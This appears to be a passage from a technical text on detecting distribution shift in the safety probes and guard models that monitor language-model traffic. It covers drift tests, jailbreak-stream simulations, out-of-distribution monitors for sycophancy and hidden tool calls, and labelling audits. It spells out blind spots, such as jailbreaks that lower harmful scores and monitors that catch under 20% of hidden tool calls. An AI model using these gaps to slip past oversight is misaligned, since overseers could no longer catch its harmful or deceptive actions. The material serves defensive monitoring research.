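With 100 scores in each sample, the KS statistic D exceeds about 0.19 by chance 5% of the time. The earlier probe has mean scores of 0 for harmless messages and 3 for harmful ones, and one message in 1,000 is harmful. If every score rises by 1, the true gap is 0.38, so 100 messages in each sample are usually enough to detect the change. If only the harmful scores fall, by 1.5, the true gap is 0.00055, because a change confined to one message in 1,000 cannot create a gap larger than 0.001. Each sample would need about 12 million messages for a gap that small to reach the 5% cutoff. The KS test therefore easily detects a shift in all scores, which a new threshold would repair, but almost never detects a fall in the harmful scores alone, which a new threshold would not repair.

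Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole activations. It uses a similarity, k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = mean k within the reference + mean k within the new window − 2 × mean k between them.

If both samples come from the same distribution, pairs from different samples are about as similar as pairs from the same sample, so the MMD is near zero. To find the threshold, the developer pools the two samples, then repeatedly splits them at random and recomputes the MMD. MMD can detect changes that don't affect the probe's scores, such as drift at right angles to the probe's weights, so many of its alarms will need no action.

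*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared ways of detecting artificial shifts in two image datasets. The best method ran each image through a classifier trained on source data and tested the classifier's outputs for a shift. For a probe, this amounts to testing the probe's scores in the same way.

Two-sample tests don't show what kind of shift occurred. A rise in scores could come from more harmful messages, an offset after a model update or a new harmless topic, and each calls for a different response. A detected shift also doesn't mean that accuracy fell. Rabanser and colleagues note that distributions change constantly and often harmlessly, and they suggest a check that needs some labels. The developer trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, labels the inputs it most confidently assigns to the target, and measures the original classifier's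 accuracy on them. This can expose errors on unfamiliar messages, but not on harmful messages that resemble harmless ones in the source data.

### Eight hundred simulated streams

Leong ran the KS test on the scores of the four safety classifiers from the importance weighting experiment. Each of 800 runs streamed 500 harmless prompts and then 300 shifted ones, while the monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with those from the start of the stream. The five kinds of shifted prompt were paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, harmful passages inside long harmless texts, public jailbreaks and prompts with adversarial suffixes. Because checking a moving window hundreds of times makes false alarms more likely, Leong recorded the highest D in each of 50 harmless streams and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

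All 800 runs eventually produced an alarm. Leong counts 694 of them (86.8%) as valid detections, meaning that the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift produced none. The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from 24 prompts for DeBERTa on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

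Leong points out that the experiment tests whether the alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm. In the condition with long texts, the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless material in 200 of the 300 prompts, yet the alarm still came after 25 to 47 prompts on average.

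The shifts were also sudden and complete. In a simulation where only some of the prompts were shifted, their share had to reach about 20% before the KS test detected them at least 80% of the time. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate with a share of 4%, after about 930 prompts. In the earlier example of a jailbreak wave, harmful messages rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of traffic, well below either share.

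False alarms occurred in 2.0% to 9.5% of the harmless 500-prompt streams, depending on the classifier. At these rates, a service handling a million messages a day would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily, so it would need longer windows or stricter thresholds. When Leong used a more varied mixture of harmless traffic that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%. On the same kind of mixture, the cumulative-sum test raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run and on 6.6% in another.

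Leong also tried MMD on the classifiers' activations in 120 streams. It raised an alarm at the first opportunity in all of them, with false alarms in 0% to 10% of harmless windows. The delay was the same for every shift, so it did not indicate which shifts were more severe.

### Unusual batches and unusual messages

An attacker who refines a jailbreak over many attempts may evade a classifier that examines one message at a time, but the attempts can still be detectable as a group. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) applies a two-sample test to batches of a language model's activations. The test needs only a reference sample free of attacks and searches for the features on which the new batch differs. On a set of Llama 3 jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The jailbreaks fell into two groups,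 requests wrapped in elaborate scaffolding and direct requests. The directions for the two groups were nearly perpendicular, so a probe trained on only one group could easily miss the other.

Out-of-distribution detectors instead score each message by how unfamiliar it is. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether they help guard models. Their benchmark, MOOD, consists of a restricted training set and seven test sets of failures absent from it, including jailbreaks, extreme sycophancy and tool calls that the model hides from the user. One detector uses perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds a text hard to predict. Another fits a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the activations of safe training conversations, then computes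 the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x from it:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The researchers added a multiple of the detector's score to the guard model's score and chose the multiple without using the seven test sets. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the results for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Monitor | Jailbreaks caught | Sycophancy caught | Hidden tool calls caught | Mean of the seven sets | Harmless Swahili flagged |
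|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 46.3% | 49.9% | 2.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 61.1% | 58.6% | 0.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 53.8% | 8.5% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 70.0% | 59.9% | 2.2% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The paper reports higher means, from 38.8% for the guard model alone to 45.7% with both detectors, because they include a test set of familiar failures. In another comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with an out-of-distribution detector did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger without one.

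No monitor caught even 20% of the hidden tool calls, false claims about tools or insecure code. Perplexity fails when only a few tokens are unusual, because averaging over the conversation dilutes them. Training on more kinds of failure improved detection of some unseen kinds, such as scheming, but made little difference to most.

The Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili, only because they were unfamiliar. Adding 20 such conversations to its reference data cut the false positive rate to 7.6% and left mean detection unchanged. Since checking 20 conversations takes little time, such a detector may be most useful for choosing which messages a person should read.

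### Estimating accuracy without labels

A probe's average confidence can be a badly misleading guide to whether its accuracy has fallen. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from a language model's activations, then added random noise to the activations. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, close to chance, while mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The noise was severe, turning each activation by roughly 40°, and the real model updates that Tsatsos studied did far less damage to ranking.

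Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a better estimate, called average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure the classifier's error on held-out source examples, say 5%.
2. Find the confidence level that 5% of these examples fall below, say 0.8.
3. Use the share of target inputs with confidence below 0.8 as the estimate of the target error.

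On shifted versions of the image datasets CIFAR and ImageNet, the estimates were off by 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points on average. For a toxicity classifier on online comments, the average error was 7.1 points, compared with 11.0 for average confidence after calibration. When the target contained new subtypes of the familiar classes, the average error was 7 to 18 points.

Garg and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every shift. Without restrictions on the classifier, we can determine its target accuracy only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumed kind of shift allow just one labelling rule for the target. In the earlier base-rate example, the probe flagged 5.85% of the target inputs, and its error on them all is about 5% under label shift and 9.3% under covariate shift.

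Even an accurate estimate of overall error can fail to reveal the most important failure, which is missing harmful messages. The probe with mean scores of 0 and 4 and a threshold of 2 has an error of 2.3% on a target in which 1% of messages are harmful, and the method estimates this correctly. If a new jailbreak then makes all harmful messages score like harmless ones, the estimate stays at 2.3% and the true error rises only to 3.2%, but the share of harmful messages missed rises from 2.3% to 98%.

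### Choosing a method and its settings

Adaptation methods have settings of their own, such as λ in CORAL, the number of components in subspace alignment and the power applied to importance weights. With target labels, a developer would try several values and keep the best. Without them, the developer needs a substitute score:

- **Importance-weighted accuracy** comes from the weighted cross-validation described earlier, and it becomes meaningless if the weights collapse.
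- **Prediction entropy** favours whichever version makes the most confident target predictions.
- **Circular validation** adapts the classifier to the target and labels the target with it. It then treats those predictions as true labels, adapts back to the source and measures accuracy on the real source labels.

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested these scores on 20 shallow adaptation methods, which work on fixed features as a probe does. The tests used 51 pairs of domains from eight real datasets, plus four simulated shifts. The correlation with true target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for importance-weighted accuracy and close to zero for entropy. Even for the two better scores, true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 when the score was close to 1. Choosing settings without target labels lowered some methods' accuracy by up to 10%.

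Circular validation can also give a perfect score to a method with zero target accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, matching the two domains swaps the labels of all target points, and adapting back to the source swaps them again, which hides the error.

The next table shows the accuracy of some methods with settings chosen without target labels. Linear optimal transport assumes that both distributions are normal and moves one onto the other with a linear map. The two text datasets are closest to a probe's situation because their features are language model embeddings, though reduced to 50 dimensions.

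| Method | Simulated label shift | Simulated conditional shift | Newsgroup posts | Amazon reviews | Mean rank on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10.7 |
| Importance weighting (KLIEP) | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 10.6 |
| CORAL | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Linear optimal transport | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 4.1 |
| Subspace alignment | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 7.8 |
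| Ordinary optimal transport | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 10.2 |
| Trained on target labels | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.6 |

Lalou and colleagues recommend simple linear methods such as CORAL and linear optimal transport when the kind of shift is unknown, because these brought modest gains and rarely did harm on the real datasets. This advice is riskier for safety probes, because the same methods lost 12 to 15 points under simulated label shift, and the rate of harmful messages in live traffic nearly always differs from the rate in training. Importance weighting seldom hurt performance but also changed it little, partly because selecting by label-free scores often produced nearly equal weights.

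The results are also slightly optimistic because the researchers used true target accuracy across the real datasets to pick the best label-free score for each method, which a developer could not do.

### What a few labels buy

Labels for a sample of target messages would make these substitute scores unnecessary. The number of labels a probe needs depends on what has changed. A threshold is a single number, so a few labels can be enough to reset it. In the earlier experiment with video questions, eight labels corrected most of the error when the base rate had changed.

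Learning a new class direction takes many more labelled examples. Even with 500 from the target dataset, the hallucination probes of Lee and colleagues reached a mean AUROC of only 0.703, against 0.931 within a dataset. The six transfers ranged from 0.641 to 0.746. The adapted probes achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance, although the researchers describe this as rapid recovery. With 200 labels or fewer, a classifier restricted to three directions did better than logistic regression on the full activation, but logistic regression did better with 500. A developer with few labels may therefore do better by fitting fewer weights.

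When harm is rare, positive examples are scarce. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* trained probes on one to ten positives, with either an equal number of negatives or many more. For spam emails, using 1,750 negatives instead of a balanced set raised AUROC by 0.045 on average and the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by 9.3 percentage points. On a test of honesty, with 340 negatives, the gains were 0.055 and 3.4 points. However, the extra negatives gave little protection against drift. On text messages, the email probes trained with many negatives caught 3.1 percentage points less spam than those trained on balanced data.

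Language models can write more positive examples. In the same study, doubling the set of positives with examples from GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but using them to multiply the set by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. The model may also refuse to write the examples. Of the GPT-4o paraphrases of harmful prompts that Leong checked by hand, 14% to 20% were refusals.

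A stronger language model can also label real traffic. This suits harm visible in the text, such as a request for malware, and Feng and colleagues used a judge model to label their training conversations. It suits hidden deception much less well, because a judge that reads only the text faces the same difficulty that Smith and colleagues describe for human labellers. A probe trained on the judge's labels would learn mainly about deception the judge can already recognise, but the main reason to read activations is to catch deception the judge misses. Writing artificial examples does not avoid the problem. According to the study of probes with few positives, people could not easily check the quality of new examples if a deceptive and highly capable model were the only system able to produce examples of its own deception.

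### The cost of an audit

Suppose a developer wants 50 harmful messages from live traffic to measure how many the probe misses. If 1% of messages are harmful, this takes about 5,000 random messages on average, and about 6,200 for a 95% chance of finding at least 50. If 0.1% are harmful, the average is 50,000. Even 50 harmful messages give a rough estimate. If the true miss rate is 25%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points.

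Sampling by score reduces the number of labels the search needs. Pinterest's six- to elevenfold gain would reduce 5,000 labels to between 450 and 830, but the saving for a probe depends on how well it ranks messages. The table uses the probe with mean scores of 0 and 3 and a threshold of 2.33, on a million messages of which 1% are harmful.

| Score | Messages | Harmful messages | Labels needed per harmful message |
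|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.33 (flagged) | 17,300 | 7,490 | 2.3 |
| 1 to 2.33 | 149,600 | 2,290 | 65 |
| Below 1 | 833,200 | 230 | 3,660 |

A developer who labels only flagged messages needs about 115 labels to find 50 harmful ones, but learns nothing about the harmful messages the probe misses. Labelling 200 flagged messages and 1,500 from the middle band would yield about 110 harmful messages, 23 of which the probe missed. To estimate the miss rate, the developer multiplies the harmful share in each band by the size of the band, which corrects for the uneven sampling. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so these 1,700 labels give a more precise estimate than 5,000 random ones.

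That answer leaves out the lowest band, where messages using a new jailbreak may fall. If an attack added 2,000 harmful messages with scores below 1, the two upper bands would contain none of them. Labelling 1,000 random messages from the lowest band would give a 93% chance of finding at least one.
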